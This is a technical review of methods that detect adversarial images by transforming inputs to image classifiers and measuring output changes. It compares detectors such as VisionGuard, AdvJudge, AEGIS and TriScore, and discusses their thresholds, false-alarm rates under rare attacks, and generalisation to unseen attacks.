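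The classifier was a 34-layer network trained on about 11,000 images in 15 mostly maritime and military classes. Rotating images by 0.5 degrees changed its output by an average of 0.5 percentage points for clean images and 33 for adversarial ones. The cutoff at that angle is 0.48 + 1.5 × 2.12, or about 3.7 points. For one adversarial image, the classifier's confidence in "submarine" fell from 73% to 13%, and the label changed to "carrier ship".

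Mekala and colleagues set the cutoffs with 1,000 pairs of clean and adversarial images, and tested the detector on 2,000 images it hadn't seen.

| Transformation, 60 strengths | Adversarial images detected | Clean images passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 79.3% | 97% |
| Shear | 90% | 100% |
| Scaling | 85.3% | 100% |
| Shift | 93.7% | 100% |

The perfect scores on clean images are hard to reconcile with the decision rule. If the changes followed a normal distribution, each step would flag 6.7% of clean images, and every image has 60 chances to be flagged. The real distribution is more skewed, which lowers that share, but it has extreme values. At the first shift step, the largest change among the clean images used for calibration was 74.8 points, against a cutoff of about 11. It would be surprising if no unseen clean image changed that much. The shifts, as described, are also odd because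 they start at 5% of the image's width and grow by 2 percentage points a step, so the last 12 would move the picture entirely out of the frame.

The test covers only FGSM, with a budget of 0.01. Even at 0.05, the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about half, so many attacks at 0.01 probably failed. The detection rates therefore depend on whether the adversarial set includes failed attacks.

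### VisionGuard

*VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) compresses the image instead of rotating, flipping or shifting it. The detector saves the image as a JPEG at quality 92, a barely visible change, and runs the classifier on both versions. It then computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two outputs in both directions and keeps the smaller value.

Taking the smaller of the two divergences matters when one of the outputs is very confident. Suppose the classifier outputs (0.60, 0.40) for an image and (0.999, 0.001) for its compressed copy. The label is the same, but the classifier is more certain. The divergence is 2.09 in one direction and 0.50 in the other, so keeping the smaller value makes a false alarm less likely.

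The table gives the range of AUROC values across the attack settings that Kantaros and colleagues tried.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.571–0.759 | 0.769–0.841 | 0.897–0.998 |
| PGD | 0.798–0.937 | 0.892–0.937 | 0.945–0.987 |
| JSMA | 0.717–0.917 | 0.939–0.942 | ran out of memory |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.947–0.963 | 0.848–0.872 | 0.856–0.979 |

The gradient attacks FGSM and PGD are easiest to detect on ImageNet, which has the largest images. The check took an average of 0.08 seconds per ImageNet image. Random noise had little effect on it. When Kantaros and colleagues used the check to tell clean images from noisy ones, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 on all three datasets.

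These values aren't directly comparable with those for other detectors, because Kantaros and colleagues' positive class includes failed attacks, which are harder to detect, and clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The second group is large because their ImageNet classifier mislabels about 27% of clean images. A user who only wants to detect attacks would count an alarm on a misclassified clean image as false.

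Kantaros and colleagues also report that rotation and bit reduction performed poorly, but they give no figures. Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for rotation, which in their tests caught far more BIM images than Feature-filter, the transformation closest to JPEG. One possible reason is the attack budget, which was at most 0.04 for PGD in the VisionGuard tests and 0.1 for BIM in Liu and colleagues' tests.

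Researchers still propose detectors that threshold a single score. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes one that slides a mask across the image and uses entropy to measure how much the classifier's confidence fluctuates as the mask hides different parts.

### Comparing labels or whole distributions

The crudest score records only whether the label changed. Liu and colleagues describe Feature-filter as working this way. This score needs no threshold, so the operator has nothing to adjust, and the false positive rate is how often the transformation changes the label of a clean image. The score also misses an adversarial image when the transformation lowers the probability of the wrong class but that class still ranks highest.

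The metamorphic test solves both problems by tracking the probability of the original label. This score is closely related to the L1 distance. If the original label loses probability and no other class does, the L1 distance is exactly twice the loss. In the worked example, the losses are 0.04 and 0.75, and the L1 distances are 0.08 and 1.50. The L1 distance is more than twice the loss only when another class loses probability too.

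This may be why the choice of distance made little difference for Bahat and colleagues. Xu and colleagues chose L1 as a natural measure without testing alternatives. *AEGIS* (2026) also lists entropy and prediction variance among the measures in use, and criticises most detectors for relying on only a few.

### Softmax temperature

Softmax can divide every logit by a temperature T, usually 1, before taking the exponential. A lower temperature raises the top class's probability relative to the others, so the score depends mostly on the few most probable classes.

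Setting T = 0.5 is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the worked example, this lowers the clean score from 0.007 to 0.003 and raises the adversarial score from 1.41 to 3.31. It can also raise the scores of clean images on which the classifier is undecided. If a transformation changes the output from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.40, 0.60), lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the score from 0.08 to 0.31. An operator who changes the temperature therefore has to set the threshold again. Bahat and colleagues used T = 1 by default and lowered it to about 0.15 against attackers who know the detector, which made evasion considerably harder.

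### Maximum or average

A detector that uses several transformed copies of an image has to combine several distances into one score. Xu and colleagues take the maximum because different squeezers undo different attacks, and they expect the squeezer that works to produce the largest distance. The same reasoning applies to the metamorphic test, where one large change is enough to flag an image.

Taking the maximum also means that a clean image is scored by whichever transformation changed the model's output most. If three squeezers each independently exceeded a threshold on 5% of clean images, at least one would exceed it on 14%. The operator then has to raise the threshold to get back to 5%, and can miss attacks that a single squeezer would have caught. On ImageNet, the best single squeezer detected 96% of the images from one L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, while the combination detected 92%. Xu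 and colleagues suggest that a separate threshold for each squeezer might avoid this loss.

Averaging reduces the effect of one odd result on a clean image, but it can also dilute a real signal. If one of nine copies gives a distance of 1.50 and the others each give 0.05, the average is only 0.21. Wu and colleagues recommend averaging over many transformations when they are random, because a single one may have an unusual effect. Bahat and colleagues found that the maximum and the average both performed about as well as a single transformation, possibly because each transformation alone already detected nearly everything.

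### A threshold fits the data behind it

Scores from different transformations have very different scales. Liu and colleagues chose thresholds ranging from 0.001 (reduction to 6 bits) to 1.095 (vertical flip). For the same target false positive rate, feature squeezing needed a threshold of 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.14 on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 detector flags an image only if at least 57% of the probability moves to other classes. A threshold this high shows that the squeezers often disturb the model's output on clean images. Reducing CIFAR-10 images to one bit per colour pushed the threshold to 1.9997, and the detection rate fell to 1%.

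The threshold may miss its intended false-alarm rate even on the same kind of data. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% on ImageNet and measured 8.3% on new clean images, though chance could explain part of the difference because each half of their data had only about 450 clean images. A lasting change in the incoming images would be more serious. Small shifts mostly disturb predictions on oddly framed photographs, so an operator who sets the threshold on carefully framed ones and then receives casual snapshots should expect more false alarms than planned.

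Thresholding also requires adversarial images to score higher than clean ones. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) reports an exception for the EfficientNetB0 network, where a median filter lowered accuracy on clean images by 44.8 percentage points but changed none of the predictions on adversarial images. A detector that flagged large changes would have flagged mostly clean images.

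How an operator picks the threshold also reflects which errors they think matter. Kantaros and colleagues use a set of adversarial images to plot detection rate against false positive rate, then choose the point on the curve closest to 100% detection with no false positives. This method gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight, so it selects a threshold with 10% false alarms and 10% missed attacks over one with 1% false alarms and 15% missed attacks.

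### When attacks are rare

That preference makes little sense if almost all images are clean. Xu and colleagues limit the false positive rate instead of maximising accuracy for this reason. Even so, a limit of 5% is high for most uses. The table shows the results for a million images if the detector catches 86% of attacks, as feature squeezing did on ImageNet, and wrongly flags 5% of clean images.

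| Share of images that are adversarial | Attacks flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 430,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,600 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 860 | 49,950 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The first row resembles the balanced sets in most published tests. In the third row, a reviewer would check 59 flagged images for each attack found. For half of the flags to be correct at that attack rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

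Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the detector miss many more attacks. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.9% to 1.3%, the detection rate fell from 85% to 62%. Even at the lower false positive rate, if one image in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 5% of the flagged images would be attacks. Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify, because a single false alarm in a test with 450 clean images already gives a rate of 0.2%.

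How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does after one. Asking a user for another photo is a minor inconvenience. Xu and colleagues also imagine a drone that returns to base when it detects an attack. If it wrongly flagged one clean image in 20, it would turn back on almost every flight.

Combining alarms from several images can help. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur and Kantaros, 2023) runs VisionGuard on the frames of a video and takes a majority vote. If false alarms were independent and affected 5% of frames, a majority of five frames would be wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of the time. But false alarms in real video are not independent, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene and a view that triggers a false alarm in one will probably do so in the next.

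## Detectors that learn from many transformed copies

A single threshold flags a large score regardless of which transformation caused it. But a classifier may often change its label for a clean photo after a 50-degree rotation and rarely after a one-pixel shift, so the same change in output can be harmless after the rotation but suspicious after the shift. A detector can learn these differences by running the classifier on many transformed copies of each image and training a second, smaller model on the outputs.

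### Forty-five versions of one image

Tian and colleagues built a detector of this kind for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It works in four steps:

1. Shift the image up, down, left or right by one or two pixels, or leave it in place. This gives nine versions.
2. Rotate each version by five angles, which are −30, −15, 0, 15 and 30 degrees for MNIST and −50, −25, 0, 25 and 50 degrees for CIFAR-10. This gives 45 versions.
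3. Run the classifier on all 45 and record the ten logits from each, which makes a list of 450 numbers.
4. Pass the list to a small neural network that returns a number between 0 and 1, and flag the image if the number is above 0.5.

The small network has one hidden layer of 128 units for MNIST and adds a second of 32 units for CIFAR-10, with about 60,000 weights in either case.

The network can construct a distance even though none of these steps computes one. For example, a hidden unit with a weight of +1 on the dog logit of the original image and −1 on the dog logit of a shifted copy measures how far the dog score fell. Training adjusts these weights, so the network can learn which drops suggest an adversarial image and which are common on clean images.

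Tian and colleagues trained the network on clean images and on Carlini-Wagner images with randomly chosen target classes. They made four detectors for each dataset. Three learned from adversarial images at a single confidence level (κ = 0, 20 or 40), and the fourth, which learned from all three levels, did best overall. Their main result is that the method detects nearly 99% of Carlini-Wagner images from oblivious attackers. In a separate comparison on MNIST at κ = 0, also against oblivious attackers, it caught 96%, while two earlier trained detectors that don't use transformed copies each caught 99%.

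The detector trained at κ = 20 also caught images with higher confidence, but the one trained only at κ = 0 didn't generalise as well. This may be because the 45 versions include the untransformed image. At κ = 0, but not at κ = 20, that image's top two logits are almost equal, so a detector trained only at κ = 0 can recognise the attack from the near-tie and largely ignore the transformed copies.

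### What the removed images do to the figures

Before testing, Tian and colleagues removed the clean images that the classifier got wrong. Those images are probably the most likely to cause false alarms. Bahat and colleagues found that wrong predictions on clean images are less stable under transformations than correct ones.

Leaving misclassified clean images out of a test can understate a detector's false positive rate, especially when the classifier is less accurate. Suppose a detector flags 1% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly and 40% of those it gets wrong. The false positive rate over all clean images is 1.4% if the classifier is 99% accurate and 8.8% if it is 80% accurate. A test that leaves out the misclassified images would give 1% in both cases. The omission therefore matters little for MNIST, where most classifiers make few mistakes, and more for CIFAR-10.

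Removing failed attacks matters most for weak attacks. Tian and colleagues trained their detector only on Carlini-Wagner images but tested it on FGSM and its iterative version.

| Attack | Budget ε | Attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1 | 17.5% | 99.4% |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 48.1% | 98.9% |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.1 | 92.7% | 99.9% |
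| Iterated FGSM | 0.3 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.5 | 100% | 99.9% |

The 99.4% in the first row applies to fewer than one in five of the images the attack produced. The budgets are also very large. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn a black pixel mid-grey, and a person would see many of these changes. The detector learned something that isn't specific to the Carlini-Wagner attack, but this test doesn't show whether it would catch small changes from other attacks.

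The detector also learned from the same images as the classifier, which is a problem because the classifier has already tuned its outputs on those images. Its outputs may change less when those images are transformed than when new clean images are, so the detector may raise more false alarms in use. For this reason, Bahat and colleagues used held-out images to train a small network to catch ordinary classification errors.

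### AdvJudge

Liu and colleagues' detector, AdvJudge, takes nine scores as input instead of 450 logits. Each score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for one transformation: Gaussian noise, a maximum filter, reduction to 6 bits, Feature-filter at 0.9, a one-pixel shift, a horizontal flip, a 10-degree rotation, a shear of 0.3 and a zoom of 1.1. A network with four hidden layers of 64 units uses these scores to classify the image as clean or adversarial. Liu and colleagues trained it on the same clean, Carlini-Wagner, FGSM and BIM images they had used to choose the single thresholds.

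Combining the transformations raised the AUROC to 0.97, from 0.90 for the best single transformation, the maximum filter. The best F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.92. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the detection rate) and precision (the share of flags that are correct).

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 92% and a recall of 94% for AdvJudge, but they seem to have swapped the two labels. By their own detection rates, the horizontal flip caught 73% of adversarial images and 86% of its flags were correct, yet they list 73% as its precision and 86% as its recall. Feature-filter has the same reversal. The swap doesn't change the F1 score. AdvJudge wrongly flags about 8% of clean images if the published labels are right and about 6% if they are swapped, while the maximum filter wrongly flags 21% at its chosen threshold.

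To see which scores mattered, Liu and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. The flip score contributed most to classifying an image as adversarial, and the bit reduction score contributed least. High noise and shear scores contributed to classifying an image as clean. The noise result makes some sense, because noise disturbed clean images about as much as FGSM images (average divergences of 0.391 and 0.392), so a high noise score can indicate a fragile clean image.

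That rule can also fail, because noise disturbs Carlini-Wagner images far more than clean ones. Liu and colleagues describe a Carlini-Wagner image that AdvJudge passed as clean because its noise score of 2.938 outweighed its other scores. Any one of the nine simple detectors would have caught the image, because all nine scores were above the thresholds that Liu and colleagues had chosen for the individual transformations. Its flip score, for example, was 0.851, against a threshold of 0.130.

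### Learning from the response to noise

Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, use one kind of transformation, random noise, but record the whole range of responses to it. Let c be the predicted class and η the noise. For each noisy copy, the detector computes the relative drop

r = (F_c(x) − F_c(x + η)) / F_c(x).

If the classifier gives dog a probability of 0.74 on the image and 0.37 on a noisy copy, r is 0.5. The detector computes r for many copies and keeps 17 quantiles of the values, from 10% to 90% in steps of five percentage points. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, then uses these 17 numbers to classify the image.

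Quantiles keep information that an average loses. Suppose the probability falls by 90% on three copies in ten and doesn't change on the others. The average drop is 27%, the same as if the probability fell by 27% on every copy. In the first case, the low quantiles of the drop are 0% and the high ones are 90%, while in the second they are all 27%.

Huang and colleagues also calculate how much noise the method needs. They treat the boundary between the two classes as flat near the image. In the worst case, the adversarial image's distance from the boundary is δ, the full L2 size of the attacker's change. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value, its component towards the boundary also has standard deviation σ. One noisy copy then crosses the boundary with probability p = 1 − Φ(δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and at least one of m copies crosses with probability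 1 − (1 − p)^m. With m = 50 and p = 1/50, that is about 64%. For p to be at least 1/50, δ can be at most 2.05σ, which is about 0.10 for σ = 0.05, the setting for CIFAR-10.

In their measurements, detection held up until δ reached about 0.1 and then declined. The calculation is still only a rough guide. One crossing in 50 copies lies beyond the 90% quantile, so it would hardly change the 17 numbers. The calculation can also underestimate detection. The detector caught 98.7% of Carlini-Wagner images whose changes averaged 0.29, nearly three times the limit. That attack stops soon after crossing the boundary, so its images lie much closer to the boundary than the worst case assumes.

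The table shows the AUROC, with that of feature squeezing in brackets. Huang and colleagues chose the best single squeezer for each attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.986 (0.997) | 0.928 (0.897) | 0.919 (0.461) |
| DeepFool | 0.995 (0.995) | 0.984 (0.898) | 0.910 (0.898) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.998 (0.995) | 0.957 (0.916) | 0.869 (0.827) |

The trained detector gains most on BIM, the attack that detectors that use a single score often miss. On ImageNet, the squeezer did slightly worse than chance against BIM.

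Huang and colleagues got better results by also retraining the classifier on noisy images, which makes its predictions on clean images more stable. At a false positive rate of 5%, this raised the detection rate for Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 from 77.1% to 98.7%. It also lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy by 1% to 3%.

### A learned mask for robust adversarial images

Nesti and colleagues call adversarial images robust if they keep their wrong label when transformed. They make these images by adding terms to the attack so that it looks for a change that produces the wrong label on the image itself and on shifted, blurred and noisy copies. The resulting images fool three ImageNet networks at once (VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152 and Inception-v4), and each took about 250 seconds to make.

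These images also withstood transformations that the attack had not included. Some transformations did worse than chance at detecting them. Gaussian noise did best, but its AUROC was only about 0.82.

The remedy that Nesti and colleagues propose is a "defense perturbation", a fixed pattern of pixel changes that the detector adds to every image. In effect it is a mask that makes robust adversarial images sensitive to transformations again. They find the mask d by minimising

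L(f(x + d), current label) + Σ L(f(g(x + d)), correct label) + k‖d‖²,

where L is a loss that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the stated label, the sum runs over the transformations g, and the last term keeps the mask small. On a clean image, the current label and the correct label are the same, so the mask should change nothing. On a robust adversarial image, the mask should preserve the wrong label before the transformation and bring back the correct one after it. The two outputs then differ, and a threshold can separate them. To learn one mask for all images, Nesti and colleagues used 1,000 robust adversarial images and their clean originals.

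As a side effect, the mask makes ordinary adversarial images robust to transformation, but adding it also changes the classifier's output on those images. The detector therefore measures both the effect of adding the mask and the effect of transforming the masked image, and keeps the larger score. For each comparison, it computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions and takes the maximum. VisionGuard takes the minimum, but Nesti and colleagues found that the maximum worked significantly better in all their experiments.

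The table gives results on Inception-v4. The first figure in each cell is the share of adversarial images detected, and the second is the share of clean images wrongly flagged. L-BFGS is an early attack that, like Carlini-Wagner, searches for a small change that produces the target label.

| Detector | L-BFGS | Carlini-Wagner | Robust images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionGuard | 99.7% / 6.0% | 99.2% / 7.8% | 4.3% / 14.9% |
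| Random resizing and padding | 98.3% / 8.5% | 98.6% / 8.8% | 1.0% / 7.0% |
| Mask and Gaussian noise | 97.8% / 8.8% | 95.4% / 11.9% | 94.4% / 8.0% |

The mask lowers detection performance by a few points on ordinary attacks but improves it enormously on robust ones. Nesti and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best results for VisionGuard and their own detector, so both would probably do somewhat worse in real use. They can't explain why VisionGuard fails on the robust images, which were never tested against JPEG compression during the attack.

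The approach also relies on keeping the mask secret, because an attacker who knew it could design an image to withstand the mask as well as the other transformations. Nesti and colleagues simulated an attacker who makes a substitute mask from different images, and their detector still caught the resulting attacks. They argue that an attacker would need the exact data used to make the real mask, but say this needs more testing.

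Nesti and colleagues also use voting, but across the three networks rather than across transformations. The system tests an image on each network and flags it if at least two of the tests are positive. Even at each transformation's least favourable strength, voting raised the AUROC for Carlini-Wagner images by about 0.05 over VGG-19 alone. It added less than 0.02 over Inception-v4 alone, and with rotation it lowered the AUROC by 0.06, because the two weaker networks can outvote the best one.

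### Second classifiers and internal features

Transforming a clean image often changes the classifier's output because the classifier never learned to handle transformed images. A second classifier trained on transformed images avoids this problem. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021) train one on images put through a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and layers of finer detail. Their sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the outputs of the two classifiers. The attacker has optimised an adversarial image against only the first classifier, so the two are more likely to disagree on it than on a clean image.

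Tian, Zhou and colleagues report that their method detects adversarial images better than feature squeezing and two detectors that use internal features, especially when the attacker's changes are small. However, it requires training and maintaining a second classifier. It also fits the idea of a variation score only loosely, because a disagreement can come from the transformation or from the difference between the two models.

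Comparing features inside the network can detect changes that don't affect the class probabilities. For example, if a network has ten classes and an embedding of 512 numbers, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the ten logits, so they respond to at most nine independent directions in the embedding. A transformation can move the embedding along any of the other 503 without changing the probabilities. Experiments would have to show whether this movement helps separate adversarial images from clean ones, since clean images may move just as much.

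*AEGIS* (June 2026) combines features from inside the network with the classifier's outputs. It makes ten random copies of an image, using flips, small geometric distortions, brightness changes, motion blur, JPEG compression and blanked-out patches, and computes five numbers:

- the share of copies whose label differs from the original image's label
- the share of copies that disagree with the most common label among the copies
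- the cosine similarity between the original's early-layer features and the average over the copies
- the same similarity for a middle layer
- the average entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is undecided

The first two numbers have similar definitions but can differ greatly. If the model labels the original a dog and all ten copies cats, the first number is 1 and the second is 0. If it labels five copies dogs and five cats, both are 0.5. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and equals 1 when the directions match exactly.

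A small network turns the five numbers into evidence for each of six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, patch attacks (which alter one region heavily), functional attacks (which alter properties such as texture) and geometric attacks. It also gives an uncertainty of 6/(6 + total evidence), which is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the total is 54. A separate network classifies the image itself into the same six categories.

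On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, the AUROC was 0.961 for FGSM, 0.942 for PGD, 0.910 for patches, 0.894 for functional attacks and 0.883 for geometric ones. Removing the internal features and the label counts together, five numbers in all, lowered the overall AUROC from 0.921 to 0.887. Because both were removed at once, the test can't show whether the internal features helped.

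The description of *AEGIS* has gaps that make its results hard to interpret. The network that weighs the evidence is reportedly trained only on clean images, yet it has to identify five kinds of attack that were not in its training data. The written algorithm does not use the image-sorting network's output in the final decision, although removing that network reportedly lowers the AUROC by 0.046.

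Other detectors take their features from a self-supervised network, which learns from unlabelled images. Such networks are commonly trained to give similar embeddings to differently cropped, flipped or recoloured versions of the same picture. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022) uses such a network to examine how an image relates to its neighbours. The approach suits variation-based detection well because the network is trained directly for stability under transformations, whereas an ordinary classifier becomes stable only as far as that helps it get the labels right.

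### Attacks missing from the training data

A detector that learns from attack examples may fail on attacks it hasn't seen. Huang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this on CIFAR-10, training on each of seven attacks in turn and testing on all seven. At a false positive rate of 5%, detection rates ranged from 72% to 100%.

The choice of training attack mattered more than whether it matched the attack used in testing. A detector trained on FGSM with an L∞ budget caught 93% to 100% of the images from each attack. It caught 94% of the images from FGSM with an L2 budget, while a detector trained on that attack caught 77%. A detector trained on Carlini-Wagner images caught 99% of other Carlini-Wagner images but 79% of the images from either version of FGSM.

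This last result is much weaker than the 97% to 99% that Tian and colleagues report for the same kind of transfer. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.001 for FGSM on CIFAR-10, a hundredth of the smallest budget in Tian and colleagues' test. Higher confidence also made detection harder. When Huang and colleagues raised the average confidence of Carlini-Wagner images from 0.73 to 0.97, the share caught by a detector trained on BIM fell from 95% to 83.7%.

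| Detector | Attacks in the training data | Classifier passes per image | Results on other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Carlini-Wagner | 45 | 97–99.9% detected |
| AdvJudge | Carlini-Wagner, FGSM, BIM | 10 | Not reported |
| Huang and colleagues | One at a time | 51 with 50 noisy copies | 72–100% detected |
| Nesti and colleagues, one network | Robust images | 3 | 95–98% detected |
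| *AEGIS* | FGSM, PGD, patch, functional, geometric | 11 | AUROC 0.84–0.87 |

AdvJudge's gain over single scores was therefore measured on attacks it had been trained on. A single threshold set on clean images doesn't depend on known attacks, though it can still miss an attack. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) describes two versions of a detector that checks whether a prediction stays the same when an image's style changes. One version is trained only on clean images, while the other is also trained on specific attacks and tested on different ones.

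Attack examples also take time to make. Tian and colleagues needed about 4 seconds per Carlini-Wagner image on a laptop. At that rate, attacking each of MNIST's 60,000 training images once would take nearly three days, and they generated attacks at three confidence levels. An operator who replaces or retrains the classifier may have to repeat much of this work, because the detector has learned how one classifier responds to transformed images.

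## When the gap appears, shrinks or reverses

Transforming an adversarial image tends to change the model's output more than transforming a clean one, but the size of this gap depends on the attack, the transformation and the classifier. Clean images can also get high variation scores. In some settings the gap reverses, and the output changes more for clean images.

### Stronger attacks

Kalita and Singh measured how detection changes as the attacker's budget grows. They ran PGD against 14 published CIFAR-10 networks, using 500 test images per run and three runs per network. Before the experiment, they recorded their prediction that consistency would detect attacked images better than confidence would.

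Their consistency score uses the six mild transformations described earlier. Half of the score is the share of transformed copies that keep the original label, and the other half is one minus the average change in the highest class probability. If five of the six copies keep the label and the highest probability changes by 0.1 on average, the score is 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.87. A low score makes an image suspicious. Only one of the six transformations, a 2-degree rotation, moves pixels, so the results provide little evidence about flips and shifts.

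The table shows the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones.

| Score | Budget 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, six transformations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Embedding displacement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |

Embedding displacement is how far an image's embedding moves under the same six transformations. The Mahalanobis distance is how far the embedding lies from the clusters of the training images, so it requires no transformed copies.

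The prediction held in all 42 runs at every budget, but the comparison with confidence makes the consistency score look better than it should. The first row treats low confidence as suspicious, while PGD makes the network very confident in the wrong class, so that row's AUROC of 0.023 at 8/255 is a weak baseline. Flagging high confidence instead would give an AUROC of 0.977, higher than any in the table, though this detector would fail against a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, which leaves the wrong class barely ahead.

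In the noise row, the gap reverses at 8/255, where an attacked image is more stable than a clean one in about 94% of pairs. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, while the attacker can move every pixel value by eight steps in a chosen direction. PGD also continues after the label changes, so the image can end up far past the decision boundary. By Huang and colleagues' worst-case calculation, 50 noisy copies at this noise level would reliably expose only changes of up to about 0.02 in L2 distance, but a budget of 8/255 allows a change of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image.

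In the combined score, the other transformations outweigh the noise. Kalita and Singh give no separate result for rotation under attack, so its contribution is unknown.

Embedding displacement did better than the consistency score at every budget, which supports using the network's internal representations. Part of its advantage may come from using more information, since the consistency score ignores every class probability except the highest.

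### Other attacks

Several detectors described earlier caught nearly all Carlini-Wagner images but far fewer from FGSM or BIM. This may be because the Carlini-Wagner attack's changes are more specific to one network. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) provide indirect evidence for this explanation in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* They trained one network on ordinary MNIST digits and 14 others on digits flipped, shifted or turned by a multiple of 90 degrees. They then made adversarial images against each network and counted how often these also fooled the others.

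On average, 65.9% of the PGD images made against the ordinary network fooled the other networks, as did 49.5% of the FGSM images, 8.0% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 2.3% of the DeepFool images. Changes that fool a network trained on mirrored digits may also be more likely to keep fooling a network after a detector mirrors the image, but Liao and colleagues did not test that. They measured transfer between networks, whereas a detector compares one network's outputs before and after a transformation.

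Perturbation size could also explain the difference. Liao and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD with a limit of 0.3, which is very large, while Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool search for the smallest change that fools the model. Size is probably not the whole explanation, given the earlier feature-squeezing results for BIM.

Detection works much less well against a broad mix of attacks than against Carlini-Wagner alone. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) ran ten attacks on four ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers. The attacks included FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and the gradient-free Square attack. None of the ten was designed to evade the detector.

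One component of TriScore compares the model's output on an image with its outputs on a mirrored copy and on the central 90% of the image, enlarged to full size. It measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is based on how far each of two distributions lies from their average. Used alone, this component had an average AUROC of 0.61 in one of Gursoy and Mansard's tables and 0.55 in another, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Checking only whether the label changed gave an AUROC of 0.53, and using the highest class probability as the score gave an average of 0.60.

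Bahat and colleagues reported 0.966 for detecting Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet with a flip. An average over ten attacks could include one result that high, but the other nine would then average only 0.50 to 0.57. The studies also use different networks and distances, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference in results.

### Mistakes on clean images

A classifier's predictions also tend to be less stable on clean images it misclassifies. Bahat and colleagues found that their flip score was much better at separating correctly classified images from Carlini-Wagner images than from misclassified clean ones.

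The table compares the AUROC of the flip score, the highest class probability and a small network trained for this task in detecting mistakes on clean images. It includes results for classifiers that had extra training with an adversarial loss.

| Classifier | Highest probability | Flip score | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ordinary | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| STL-10, adversarial loss | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.868 |
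| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial loss | 0.842 | 0.825 | 0.869 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

The flip score does slightly better on the ordinary classifiers and slightly worse on those with the extra training. The 0.001 difference on CIFAR-100 is effectively a tie. On ImageNet, where Bahat and colleagues tested on 80% of the validation images, the 0.010 difference is probably real but small.

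The small network takes the logits from the original image and from five copies: mirrored, brightened or darkened by gamma correction, changed in contrast, turned grey and slightly blurred. It lists each copy's logits in the order of the original's ranking. For example, if the original gives dog 3.6, cat 2.4 and fox 0.6, and the mirrored copy gives dog 2.9, cat 3.3 and fox 0.5, the copy's list is 2.9, 3.3, 0.5. The first number always belongs to the class predicted for the original image, so the network can learn one rule for all classes. Since the network also receives the original logits, some of its advantage may come from them rather than from the transformations. Bahat and colleagues report no version that uses only the original logits.

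Kalita and Singh found that consistency was worse than confidence at this task. They used the four convolutional networks and four datasets described earlier, training only the final layer. Consistency had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the highest class probability, and scored lower in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. The difference was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073).

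| Networks | Highest probability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, new final layer | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Transformers, new final layer | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| CIFAR-10 networks, fully trained | 0.920 | 0.904 |

Consistency was least useful on confident mistakes, where an operator would most want help. Among predictions with a probability of at least 0.90, the share of copies that kept their label had an AUROC of 0.508, while the margin had 0.773. Kalita and Singh also sorted images into ten groups by margin. Within these groups, the size of the logit displacement barely separated right predictions from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.515. On clean images, a stability check therefore mostly duplicates the information in the margin, and their check made classification 8 to 15 times slower.

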